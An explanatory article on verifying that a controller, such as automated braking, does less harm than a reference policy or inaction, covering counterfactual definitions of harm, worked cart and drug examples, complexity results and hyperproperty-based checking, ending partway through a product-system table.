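# Verifying that a controller does less harm than a reference policy or inaction

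## What does it mean to verify that a controller does less harm than a reference?

A controller is a system that reads inputs and issues an output at every step, such as the software that decides when a car brakes. Verifying a controller means establishing, by proof or by calculation on a model, that its behaviour meets a stated requirement. Many safety requirements are absolute, such as the requirement that the car never hits anyone. Under a comparative requirement, people must fare no worse with the controller than they would have fared in the same circumstances with some other behaviour, called the reference policy, in its place. The reference policy might be the behaviour of a careful human driver, last year's software, or an inaction policy, which represents the controller doing nothing.

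Comparing a controller with a reference matters most where some injury is unavoidable. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which proposes mathematical rules for automated driving, uses the name "Utopia" for the statement that an automated car among human drivers will never be in an accident. A car with other cars on all sides can't stop one of them from driving into it. If an action counts as safe only when no accident can follow, this car has no safe action, and both good and bad controllers fail the requirement.

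A controller sometimes has to choose who gets hurt and how badly. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes an autonomous car that finds a stationary car ahead on a highway. The autonomous car's driver, Bob, would need up to 10 seconds to take over, and the crash is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob. Had it done nothing, the collision would have injured both drivers much more severely. A rule against injuring anyone would forbid both options. Comparing the harm can distinguish them, but the result depends on the reference. Bob is better off than if the car had done nothing, but he claims that with a warning he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt, and by that standard he is worse off.

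Road regulations already compare automated vehicles with human drivers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute notions of safety, which tolerate no risk, from relative ones, which tolerate a sufficiently low risk. It finds the relative notion in both the UN and the EU rules for automated vehicles. Those rules call a risk unreasonable when it is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". A newer UN regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, as UN News (2026) reported.

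Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains two comparisons, in a section that is not yet in force. Automated vehicles are to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety is to be better with them "than it would otherwise be". A fleet could meet the first standard but fail the second if it drove as safely as careful drivers but caused more collisions overall by adding traffic. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on how to apply the Act, calls zero collisions an unrealistic expectation. It adds a condition to the Act's two comparisons, that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group of road users.

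American rules for automatic emergency brakes set an absolute test, which can leave out crashes that the brakes cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires that a car on the test track stop without touching the vehicle or mannequin in front of it. Carmakers objected that brakes sensitive enough to pass would also brake for nothing, and that vehicles behind would run into them. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA replied that the carmakers had no data showing that false alarms would become more frequent. It also put the rule's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs, so some extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to outweigh the benefits. Part of the defence of this absolute test is therefore a comparison of totals. The question is still open. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends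 Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of 24 November 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to move the main deadline to September 2031 and asked for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

### A warehouse cart with an automatic brake

We can define the terms exactly with a much smaller example of a brake. A cart drives along a warehouse aisle. On each run, three things may happen, independently and by chance.

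| Symbol | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| P | a person steps out in front of the cart | 0.1 |
| F | a vehicle follows closely behind | 0.2 |
| N | noise in the sensor triggers the alarm | 0.1 |

The alarm S sounds if P or N holds, and the controller brakes exactly when S sounds. A cost is a number for how bad an outcome is for the person affected, and utility is its negative. If a person steps out and the cart does not brake, the cost to the pedestrian is 10. If the cart brakes with a vehicle close behind, the cost to that vehicle's driver is 3. All other costs are zero.

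The controller is only the part that reads the alarm and sets the brake. The environment is everything outside the controller that supplies its inputs and responds to its outputs, including the pedestrian, the vehicle behind and the noisy sensor. A trace is the record of inputs, states and outputs during one run. For example, one trace of the cart is "nobody in front, vehicle behind, noise, alarm, brake." A car's trace would have many thousands of steps.

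A policy is a rule for choosing outputs. In the general form that Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use, it takes everything recorded so far and returns a probability for each available action. "Brake exactly when S sounds" is a simple policy with no randomness in it. Three others serve as references:

- coast: never brake;
- always brake;
- ideal driver: brake exactly when P holds.

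The ideal driver is a standard for comparison that nobody could build with this sensor, because it reacts to the person, while the controller has only the alarm. Real-world references also vary, and the same controller can pass against one and fail against another. The Department for Transport describes three that Britain's Law Commissions considered: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. It also mentions an operator that measures its vehicles against an "ideal human driver", one who never gets distracted or tired.

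### Two kinds of model

To compare the cart with coasting, a verifier has to work out what coasting would have led to on the very same run. A structural causal model makes that possible. As Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define it, the model has background variables with a probability distribution, and an equation that fixes every other variable from its direct causes and its background variable. Once the background variables have values, everything else follows. For the cart, P, F and N are the background variables, and with B for braking the equations are:

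- S = P or N
- B = S
- pedestrian's cost = 10 if P holds and B does not, otherwise 0
- following driver's cost = 3 if F and B both hold, otherwise 0

To find what would have happened if the cart had coasted, the verifier replaces B = S with B = false and leaves P, F, N and the other equations unchanged. Setting B = true instead gives a cart that always brakes, and B = P gives the ideal driver.

Outcome statistics cannot show that a controller does less harm than a reference, as an example from Richens and colleagues illustrates. A disease kills half the patients who go without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. A second drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either drug, but only the second sometimes kills patients who would have lived without it. This difference depends on how each patient's outcome with the drug relates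 to the same patient's outcome without it, and we can never observe both.

The other model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, the actions available, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. In the medical problems that Li and colleagues study, the action is the choice of treatment, and the aim is to find a good policy for choosing it. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) uses MDPs for systems that mix chance with open choices, and calls a rule that settles those choices a scheduler. In verification, by contrast with the medical problems, a typical check is whether any scheduler can push the probability of an error above a threshold. The paper studies checks that relate two such probabilities to each other, a type it describes as understudied.

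When the controller is fixed, only the environment's choices remain open. The cart example has none, because every uncertainty in it has a probability. If nobody at the warehouse knew how often vehicles follow closely, F would become an open choice, and a claim about the cart would have to hold whatever the scheduler chose.

An MDP gives the probability of each outcome under each policy, but it does not by itself determine which outcome under one policy corresponds to which outcome under another. The equations of a structural causal model add this pairing. How much of the pairing a verifier needs depends on the claim being verified.

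### Four claims under one phrase

"The controller does less harm than the reference" can mean at least four things. Call one full setting of the background variables a circumstance; the cart has eight. Roughly from strongest to weakest, the claims are:

1. Nobody is worse off in any circumstances. The verifier compares each person's cost under the controller with the same person's cost under the reference, circumstance by circumstance.
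2. Total cost is no higher in any circumstances. The verifier adds up everyone's costs before comparing, so one person's gain can make up for another's loss.
3. The probability of making someone worse off is below a bound. Some people may lose, provided it happens rarely enough.
4. Expected cost is lower. Only the average over all circumstances counts.

Suppose a person steps out in front of the cart while a vehicle is close behind, and the cart brakes. Compared with coasting, braking spares the pedestrian 10 units of harm and causes the driver behind 3, so total harm falls from 10 to 3 but the driver is worse off. This refutes the strongest claim, that nobody is ever worse off, but not the claim about total harm. Most people would want the cart to brake here, which suggests that the strongest claim is often too strong for a controller that has to choose between people.

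Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, state the probability bound precisely for rules that decide whom to treat. The probability that a new person's outcome under the rule is worse than it would have been without treatment must be at most α, a level fixed in advance. Applied to m people, such a rule harms at most mα of them in expectation. They motivate the bound with a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. The treatment does good on average, so a decision-maker who looks only at averages would treat everyone. The bound alone is easy to meet, however. They point out that treating people at random with probability α satisfies it but does little good.

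The list is only roughly in order because the probability bound neither implies the claims about total and expected cost nor follows from them. If nobody is ever worse off, the bound holds at any level, total cost never rises, and expected cost falls if anyone has a real chance of gaining. If total cost never rises, expected cost cannot rise either. But a controller could keep the total down in every circumstance and still break the bound by often shifting small costs onto somebody. Another could meet the bound by harming people very rarely, but harm them so badly that its average cost is higher than the reference's.

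A plan with a slightly better average outcome can harm individuals much more often, as a hypothetical example from Li and colleagues shows. Four patients each face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time, and surgery harms a patient if medication would have given that patient a better outcome. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, so someone maximising the average would choose it, but its average harm rate is one half. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29, with an average harm rate of one quarter.

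The cart shows the same divergence in a single run. Nobody steps out, but noise sets off the alarm while a vehicle is close behind. The cart brakes unnecessarily, and the driver behind suffers a harm of 3. If the cart had coasted, nobody would have been harmed. This one case refutes both the claim that nobody is worse off than under coasting and the claim that total harm is never higher than under coasting.

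Something similar happens on real roads. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) describes an investigation into about 250,000 trucks that may brake automatically for obstacles that are not there. The agency calls this a hazard to other motorists. It had reviewed 347 reports that may relate to the fault, including 24 that involved a crash and 13 that involved an alleged injury.

The cart's controller still does less harm than coasting on average, as a crude bound shows. Coasting does a harm of 10 to a pedestrian on one run in ten, which averages 1 per run. The controller always brakes for a person, so it can only harm the driver behind. Even a cart that braked on every run would do that driver a harm of 3 on one run in five, an average of 0.6. The controller brakes less often, so its expected harm is at most 0.6, well below coasting's. But the driver in the false-alarm run is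 still 3 worse off than if the cart had had no brake.

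## How is harm defined by comparison with what would otherwise have happened?

Judging an act by what would otherwise have happened is an old idea in moral philosophy, called the counterfactual comparative account of harm. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) states formally that, on this account, an event harms a person overall exactly when that person would be better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. In the earlier false-alarm example, now with a vehicle close behind, the cart brakes and the driver behind is hurt. The braking harmed the driver because in the closest world without it, the noise and the vehicle are still there, but the cart rolls on and the driver is unhurt. People can argue about which world is closest in everyday cases, but a structural causal model specifies it by keeping the values of the background variables and changing only the equation for the action.

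Counterfactual accounts of harm are the dominant ones in philosophy, according to the abstract of Adam Wingårdh's LSE paper *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), but they have many critics. The philosopher Ben Bradley complained, in a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, that "the notion of harm is a Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with better-behaved notions. He considered two problems very serious: preemption, where something else would have done the same damage anyway, and omission, where merely failing to give someone a benefit counts as harming them. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, lists further objections, including that the account struggles to explain how an act that benefits someone can also harm them. A competing family of accounts holds that to harm someone is to cause them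 to be in a bad state. According to *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, probably neither family is right.

A requirement on a controller has to define a quantity that can be computed and that matters to the people affected. It doesn't have to match every use of the word "harm". Two groups of researchers proposed such quantities in 2022, and their definitions disagree even on simple cases.

### Rerunning the case with the reference action

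Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual comparative account into a number. Their definition needs a structural causal model, a utility function for the person affected, and a "default action", which plays the part of the reference policy. The default action need not be inactivity. For a medicine it might be a placebo, and for a negligent medical decision it might be standard clinical practice. Given a record of what happened, the calculation has three steps:

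1. Infer the background variables. The record rules out some of their values and makes others more or less likely.
2. Replace the action with the reference action, leave everything else alone, and solve the equations for the new outcome.
3. Subtract the actual utility from the reference utility, count a negative result as zero, and average over the background values that remain possible.

In symbols, the harm is

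harm(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

where a is the action taken, ā the reference action, x the context (whatever the action cannot influence), and y the observed outcome. The sum runs over the outcomes y\* that the reference action might have led to, and P(y\* | a, x, y) is the probability of each, given everything in the record. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

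Suppose the record of one run of the cart shows an alarm, braking and a vehicle close behind, but not whether a person had stepped out. The alarm sounds on 19% of runs and a person steps out on 10%, so the probability that there was a person is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and the probability that the alarm was only noise is about 0.47. The actual total cost was 3. If there was a person, coasting would have led to a total cost of 10, so braking gave a benefit of 7. If there was only noise, coasting would have led to a total cost of 0, so braking did a harm of 3. The harm on this run is therefore 0.47 × 3, or about 1.4, and the benefit is 0.53 × 7, or about 3.7. Both are positive because the record doesn't show which case occurred.

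To judge an action in advance, Richens and colleagues average harm and benefit over all the outcomes it might have. They then prove a theorem that connects these averages with ordinary expected utility:

expected utility of the action − expected utility of the reference action = expected benefit − expected harm

The proof starts with any pair of outcomes, one under the action and one under the reference. Let d be the gain in utility from the reference to the action. If d is positive, the benefit is d and the harm is zero. If d is negative, the harm is −d and the benefit is zero. In both cases benefit minus harm equals d, and averaging over all pairs gives the theorem.

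We can check the theorem on the cart, with coasting as the reference and everyone's costs added together.

| Circumstances | Probability | Cost with controller | Cost if coasting | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in front, vehicle behind | 0.02 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Person in front, no vehicle behind | 0.08 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Noise only, vehicle behind | 0.018 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
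| All others | 0.882 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Expected harm is 0.018 × 3 = 0.054. Expected benefit is 0.02 × 7 + 0.08 × 10 = 0.94. The difference, 0.886, equals the drop in expected cost from 1.0 with coasting to 0.114 with the controller.

An MDP is enough to compute the left side of the theorem. The right side splits the same number into harm and benefit, which requires the pairing of outcomes that a structural causal model adds. A verifier who knows only that average cost has fallen by 0.886 therefore can't tell whether the controller harms nobody or does a great deal of harm and slightly more good. Anyone who thinks harm deserves more weight than benefit needs to know the two amounts separately.

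### Adding before or after comparing

The split also depends on whose utility goes into the formula. Richens and colleagues write their definition for a single person, but the table above pools the costs to the pedestrian and the driver behind as if they were one person. This hides the driver's loss in the first row, where a person is in front and a vehicle is behind. The driver loses 3 and the pedestrian is spared 10, so the pooled calculation records a benefit of 7 and no harm.

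Counting person by person raises the expected harm and the expected benefit by the same amount. The driver behind loses 3 whenever the cart brakes with a vehicle close behind, which has probability 0.19 × 0.2 = 0.038, so the expected harm to drivers is 0.114. The pedestrian gains 10 on one run in ten, an expected benefit of 1.0. The net is still 0.886, but the expected harm has more than doubled, from 0.054 to 0.114. The extra 0.06 is the harm to the driver in the first row (0.02 × 3).

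So "the expected harm is at most 0.1" is true of this cart on the pooled count and false on the individual count. A specification with such a bound is incomplete unless it says whether to add across people before or after comparing. The individual count is closer to the philosophical account, which is about what happens to a person. The pooled count measures whether the group as a whole did worse.

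### Causing an outcome below a default

Beckers and colleagues define harm in terms of causation. An act harms a person if two conditions hold. First, the outcome has a utility below a default utility, a benchmark that depends on the situation. Second, the act, rather than some alternative act, is an actual cause of that outcome occurring rather than a better one, the contrast outcome. Under this definition, merely failing to give someone a present is not harm, because receiving one is not part of the benchmark.

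The simplest kind of cause is a but-for cause, an act without which the outcome would have been different. "Actual cause" is a broader term. To test for it, one can hold some other variables at their actual values and check whether changing the act changes the outcome. If one holds nothing fixed, this is the but-for test. An actual cause must also contain no superfluous parts.

The difference matters for Bob, whose car steered into the safety fence to avoid a stationary car. Suppose his utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the fence injures him, and 0 if the collision injures him. With doing nothing as the reference, the definition of Richens and colleagues gives a benefit of 0.5 and no harm, because Bob would otherwise have been worse off. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary one. If the car had also not steered into the fence, Bob would have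 been unhurt. The steering is therefore an actual cause of his being injured rather than unhurt, and if the default is being unhurt, the car harmed him.

A second notion, strict harm, softens this verdict by also requiring that the alternative act would not actually have left the person even worse off. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can say that the harm was justified. Bob objects that the car could also have warned him. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, then the car strictly harmed him. The definition does not settle the dispute, but it shows that the dispute is about which actions were available to the car.

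Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the definition from whether there was harm to how much. In the paper's 2026 revision, the harm relative to one alternative is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

where d is the default utility, u(o) the utility of the actual outcome and u(o′) that of the contrast outcome. If several alternatives pass the causal test, the one that gives the largest number counts. If none does, the harm is zero.

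They use a restaurant tip to show why the formula takes the lower of the two benchmarks. The bill is $100, the custom is to tip 20%, and the utility of a tip to the waiter is its size in dollars divided by 100, so the default is 0.2. If Alice has only $5 in cash and no way of getting more, the most she can give is worth 0.05, and that becomes the benchmark. Leaving all $5 then does no harm, while leaving $1 does a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, the benchmark is the default of 0.2, so any tip of $20 or more does no harm, although $30 would please the waiter most.

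If the default for each person in the cart example is that nobody is hurt, the controller's braking still has an expected harm of 0.114, because it causes the driver behind a loss of 3 in the same circumstances as before. But coasting now has an expected harm of 1.0, because a cart that coasts into a pedestrian when it could have braked does that pedestrian a harm of 10. With coasting as the reference policy, the definition of Richens and colleagues gives coasting zero harm, even when the cart hits someone.

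### The two drugs under both definitions

The two drugs from the earlier example, each with a recovery rate of 80%, bring out the disagreement in numbers.

Richens and colleagues build a causal model with three independent background variables. Half the patients are robust and would recover untreated. Two fifths are resistant to the first drug, which does nothing for them. One fifth are allergic to the second, which kills them. A patient given the first drug dies only if resistant and not robust (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), and a patient given the second dies only if allergic (0.2).

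If the reference is no treatment, a drug harms the patients who die on it but would have lived without it. The first drug harms nobody, because everyone who dies on it lacks the robustness to survive untreated. The second drug harms the patients who are both allergic and robust, who make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of all patients. Each drug raises survival by 30 percentage points. By the theorem, this increase is the percentage of patients who benefit minus the percentage harmed, which is 30 − 0 for the first drug and 40 − 10 for the second.

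Recovery rates alone would not have given these figures. They imply only that the share harmed can't exceed either the share who die on the drug or the share who would live without it. That upper limit is 20% for each drug.

Beckers and colleagues get 16% for the first drug and 20% for the second. Their default is that the patient is cured, which seems reasonable to them when such effective treatments exist. They also compare each option with every other option and use actual causation. Changing the assumptions one at a time in the three-variable model shows where the difference comes from.

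| Option | Worse off than if untreated | Worse off than under some other option | Same, but with actual causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 46% | 46% |
| First drug | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Second drug | 10% | 16% | 20% |

The 16% for the first drug comes entirely from the wider comparison. Of the 20% who die on it, four fifths are not allergic to the second drug and would have survived on it. For the second drug, the wider comparison adds the 6% who would have died untreated but would have recovered on the first drug.

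The last 4% come from actual causation. These patients are allergic to the second drug, resistant to the first and not robust, so they die whatever the doctor does. The second drug kills them before the disease can. If we hold fixed the fact that the disease did not kill them and take away the drug, they live, so the drug caused their deaths. The first drug has no effect on them, and the disease kills them. Beckers and colleagues find no fact to hold fixed that would change this outcome, so the first drug did not cause these deaths.

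The two drugs tie in the middle column. When every option counts as a possible reference, the second drug is worse only because of the 4% of patients who were going to die anyway. The second drug is more harmful under both definitions, but for quite different reasons.

Percentages of people serve well here because the only outcomes are life and death. With more than two outcomes they can mislead, as Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show with a hypothetical tuberculosis example. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects) and compare three options:

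- no treatment: one sixth of patients die (1) and the rest keep a latent infection (4);
- strong antibiotics: half develop an extensively drug-resistant infection (2) and half recover with side effects (5);
- weak antibiotics: five sixths develop a less resistant infection (3) and one sixth recover without side effects (6).

However patients' outcomes under the three options are paired, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than untreated. A doctor who switches whenever the switch benefits at least as many patients as it harms would therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than if untreated. Sawant and Stensrud take this as a reason to define harm by expected utility instead.

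The same could happen to a controller whose maker checks each software version only against the previous one. Every update might leave most people better off, yet the tenth version might still be worse for most people than the first. This can happen because the comparison counts how many people are better or worse off and ignores by how much. If we use the ranks as utilities, all three options average 3.5, so expected benefit equals expected harm in each comparison, by the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Net amounts can't form a cycle, because each is the difference between two fixed averages.

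### What each side objects to

Beckers and colleagues first object that the default action never counts as harmful. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. Likewise, if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so a policy of treating nobody would rank above the second drug on harm alone.

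Richens and colleagues answer that this is a misunderstanding. They claim only that no action is harmful compared with itself, not that the default action is harmless. Someone who asks whether the drug harmed the allergic patient is comparing it with giving no treatment, and by that comparison the drug did harm. This is a fair answer, but it makes the result depend heavily on the choice of reference, so a report that a controller "does no harm" means little unless the reader knows what the controller was compared with.

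The second dispute is about causation. Beckers and colleagues argue that the but-for test misses harm in cases of preemption. Richens and colleagues can identify the harm in these cases by restricting the comparison to certain causal paths. Beckers and colleagues reply that this lets the modeller tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way to choose the paths.

Richens and colleagues argue that defining harm by actual causation counts some harmless choices as harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a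 rescue attempt would have succeeded. The officer's decision to stay on the bank is therefore an actual cause of the death, and with survival as the default, it counts as harm. Richens and colleagues consider this verdict plainly wrong, which seems right.

They also doubt that anyone can set the default utility sensibly. Suppose Bob has $1, a thief steals K dollars from him through his credit card, and a colleague takes pity and gives him K dollars. Bob ends up with $1. If the default is $1, he is not below it, so the theft counts as harmless. For the full theft to count as harm, the default would have to be at least 1 + K dollars, so it would depend on how much the thief chose to take. Their own basic definition also gives the wrong answer here unless they add a restriction on paths that keeps the colleague's gift in place when the theft is removed.

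Their last complaint about content is that, in the wider comparison, Beckers and colleagues measure an act against the best alternative in each circumstance, as if the doctor could see every patient's genes. In drug trials, doctors normally call a drug less effective for a group of patients if it helps them less than another drug does, and harmful only if it is worse than no treatment.

For checking a controller against a reference policy, the definition of Richens and colleagues is the better fit, because the reference is part of the question. The cart reacts to an alarm, and it would be odd to count it as harmful for failing to do what only a cart with perfect sensors could do, unless someone deliberately chose the ideal driver as the reference. The definition of Beckers and colleagues is still useful for assessing the reference itself. It assigns coasting a harm of 1.0, which a comparison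 against coasting cannot reveal. Neither definition is the only right one. According to *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), there is often no single correct notion of harm, and the choice between individual and aggregate harm, between causal pathways and between baselines depends on the application.

### How hard is harm to compute?

The choice of definition also affects how much computation is needed. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an act harmed someone, in a single known circumstance, is DP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class DP. A DP problem is to decide whether two conditions both hold. One is an NP condition, where a yes is quick to check given the right evidence, and the other is a co-NP condition, where a no is quick to check in the same way. For harm, the NP condition is that some alternative act, with some set of variables held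 fixed, leads to a better outcome, and the co-NP condition is that the cause has no superfluous parts.

Computing the amount of harm is complete for the class FP^NP[log n], which contains the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time with a logarithmic number of calls to a solver for NP problems. The algorithm lists the possible amounts of harm in order and finds the right one by binary search, calling the solver once per step. Both problems probably take time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case.

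Beckers and colleagues don't expect this to be much of an obstacle. Many models of interest have few variables, and large ones may have symmetries that make them easier. They also think the but-for test is often good enough, and when it is, the time grows only polynomially with the number of combinations of values the act can take. Richens and colleagues are more concerned. Their main application is a model of drug doses, where the dose can be any number in a range, so nobody can check every alternative.

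Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, present the first method that provably finds every actual cause of an event and reports no false ones. It works backward through the equations from the outcomes that did not occur, instead of trying alternative values one at a time. They show that it is practical on random models with yes-or-no variables and up to 15 nodes, though it is still exponential in the worst case. The method would easily handle the cart, but not a car's trace with thousands of steps.

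Checking for an actual cause can be easier in models with a particular structure, such as fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to show how small failures combine into large ones. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that the check takes only polynomial time in these diagrams under the version of the definition that Beckers and colleagues use. The algorithms in *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) enforce the rule against superfluous parts only approximately, and they take the causal test itself as an input, so users can choose the definition they prefer. An approximate search is a weak basis for verification because failing to find a cause does not prove there is none.

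A controller is harder to assess than a single decision because it acts at every step. With two possible outputs and 100 steps, there are 2^100 alternative sequences of outputs, more than 10^30, which is too many to compare one by one even under the simple but-for test. With a fixed reference policy, there is only one alternative in each circumstance, so the verifier solves the equations twice, once with the controller and once with the reference. For the cart, that makes sixteen small calculations. For a car, there are far too many circumstances to list, so the verifier needs a way to compare the two systems in all of them at once.

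## How does comparing two systems become a check on one?

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach and reports any run that breaks a requirement. It works on one system, but a claim about comparative harm involves both the controller and the reference policy. Sometimes a verifier can write the reference policy into the requirement and check the controller alone. Otherwise, the verifier can build a single system that runs both side by side.

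### When one run is enough

Most requirements in verification are trace properties. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of traces, and a system satisfies the property if all its traces are in the set. One of the paper's examples is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A single trace with a file read followed by a network write proves that the system breaks the rule.

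The comparison between the cart and coasting can take the same form. A coasting cart costs the pedestrian 10 if a person steps out (P), and otherwise costs nobody anything. The claim that the controller's total cost never exceeds coasting's therefore amounts to a requirement on each trace:

- if P holds, the total cost is at most 10;
- if P does not hold, the total cost is 0.

The requirement doesn't involve a second cart, so a model checker can test it on the controller alone. The false alarm with a vehicle behind violates the requirement because P is false and the cost is 3.

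This works because coasting is a known, deterministic function of inputs that the trace records. Many references are not so simple:

- The reference may have hidden state. Last year's software might start each shift with settings carried over from earlier shifts, and the same inputs would lead to different outputs under different settings.
- It may have open choices. A rulebook for careful drivers could permit both braking and swerving.
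- It may involve chance. A human driver's reaction time varies.
- The environment may respond to it. If a pedestrian jumps back on seeing the cart brake, a coasting cart would have received different inputs from the recorded ones, and we have to decide what "equal inputs" means.

In these cases the controller's trace doesn't determine how much harm the reference would have done, so the claim has to be about several runs at once.

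### Claims about pairs of runs

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a system's whole set of traces a hyperproperty. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's set of traces is one of them. An example is the requirement that the mean response time over all runs is at most one second. Fast runs can make up for a slow one, so we can't check this requirement by judging each run in isolation.

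Some hyperproperties are much easier to check than this. In a k-safety hyperproperty, k finite runs are always enough to prove a violation, however those runs continue and whatever other runs the system has. Determinism is 2-safety, since two runs with the same inputs and different outputs disprove it. The claim that the controller's total cost is no higher than the reference's in any circumstances is also 2-safety. One run of each, with the same inputs and a higher cost for the controller, disproves it. The claim about expected cost is more like the one about mean response time. Further runs with lower costs might bring the average down, so no finite collection of runs can disprove it, and a verifier has to work with probabilities.

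Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced a language for such claims called HyperLTL. It extends linear temporal logic, which describes how a single trace unfolds, using operators such as G for "at every step from now on". HyperLTL adds the quantifiers "for all traces" (∀) and "for some trace" (∃), and it marks which trace each fact is about. In this notation, the harm claim is

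∀π ∀π′. ( ctrl(π) ∧ ref(π′) ∧ G( in(π) = in(π′) ) ) → G( cost(π) ≤ cost(π′) )

The property holds if, for every trace π of the controller and every trace π′ of the reference with equal inputs at every step, the controller's accumulated cost never exceeds the reference's. HyperLTL quantifies over the traces of one system, so the model has to contain both policies. It selects one policy at the start of each run, follows it throughout, and labels the trace with that policy.

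Clarkson and colleagues designed HyperLTL for computer security. The harm claim adapts one of their formulas, which requires two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs, so that an observer learns nothing about secrets. Most methods for comparing runs come from security or from proving that two programs are equivalent, such as a program before and after a compiler optimises it. To apply these methods to harm, we replace the equality between outputs with an inequality between costs.

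The G before the costs requires the controller's total cost to be no higher than the reference's at every step. Suppose the controller brakes and hurts the driver behind at step 3, while the reference would have coasted and hit a pedestrian at step 5. The controller has the lower total by the end, but its total is higher at steps 3 and 4, so the claim fails. A verifier who cares only about final totals can use runs of a fixed length and compare the costs only at the end.

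The G before the inputs requires them to agree at every step, which leaves a loophole. If they agree until an injury occurs and differ afterwards, the condition fails and the formula is true despite the injury. We can close the loophole by requiring the inequality between costs to hold at every step until the inputs first differ. The claim is then strictly 2-safety, because nothing that happens later can undo a violation.

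If the reference has open choices, a verifier must also decide whether the second quantifier is "for all" or "for some". "For all" requires the controller to do no worse than anything the reference might have done, while "for some" only requires that the reference could have done as badly. For example, the reference might be a driver who may either brake or coast. In the false-alarm case, the cart brakes and does 3 units of harm. The driver could have braked too, with the same harm, or coasted and done none, so the cart fails the "for all" version but passes the "for some" version. Every controller passes the "for some" version against this driver, who could always have done whatever the controller did, so that version is worthless when the reference is very permissive.

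*Synthesizing Reactive Systems from Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple test of whether a claim needs two traces, for formulas in which every quantifier is "for all". The test replaces all the trace variables with a single one. The paper proves that if the result isn't equivalent to the original, no formula about single traces is. With only one variable, the harm claim would compare a trace's cost with itself, which is trivially true, while the original claim can be false. The general claim therefore needs two traces. The shortcut for coasting needed only one because we fixed the reference in advance and worked out its cost by hand.

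### Building the product

A product system runs two systems side by side. Each of its traces pairs a trace of one system with a trace of the other, step by step, so a relation between the two systems becomes an ordinary property of the product. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any k-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of a product of k copies of it. They also point out that a requirement relating several different systems can become a requirement on their product, which is the case we need.

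For a controller and a reference, the construction goes as follows:

1. Pair the states. Each state of the product consists of one state of the controlled system and one state of the reference system.
2. Give both sides the same inputs.
3. Add a counter D, which starts at zero. At every step, add the controller's cost to it and subtract the reference's.
4. Search for a reachable state in which D is above zero.
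5. If there is one, split the path that leads to it into its two halves. The result is a counterexample made of two runs, with the same inputs and a higher cost for the controller.

The cart's product with coasting has one step and eight possible inputs. As before, F means a vehicle is close behind and N means there is sensor noise.

| P | F | N | Does the controlled cart brake? | Controller's cost | Coasting's cost | D |
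|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | either | yes | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| true | false | either | yes | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| false | true | true | yes | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| false | true | false | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| false | false | true | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| false | false | false | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

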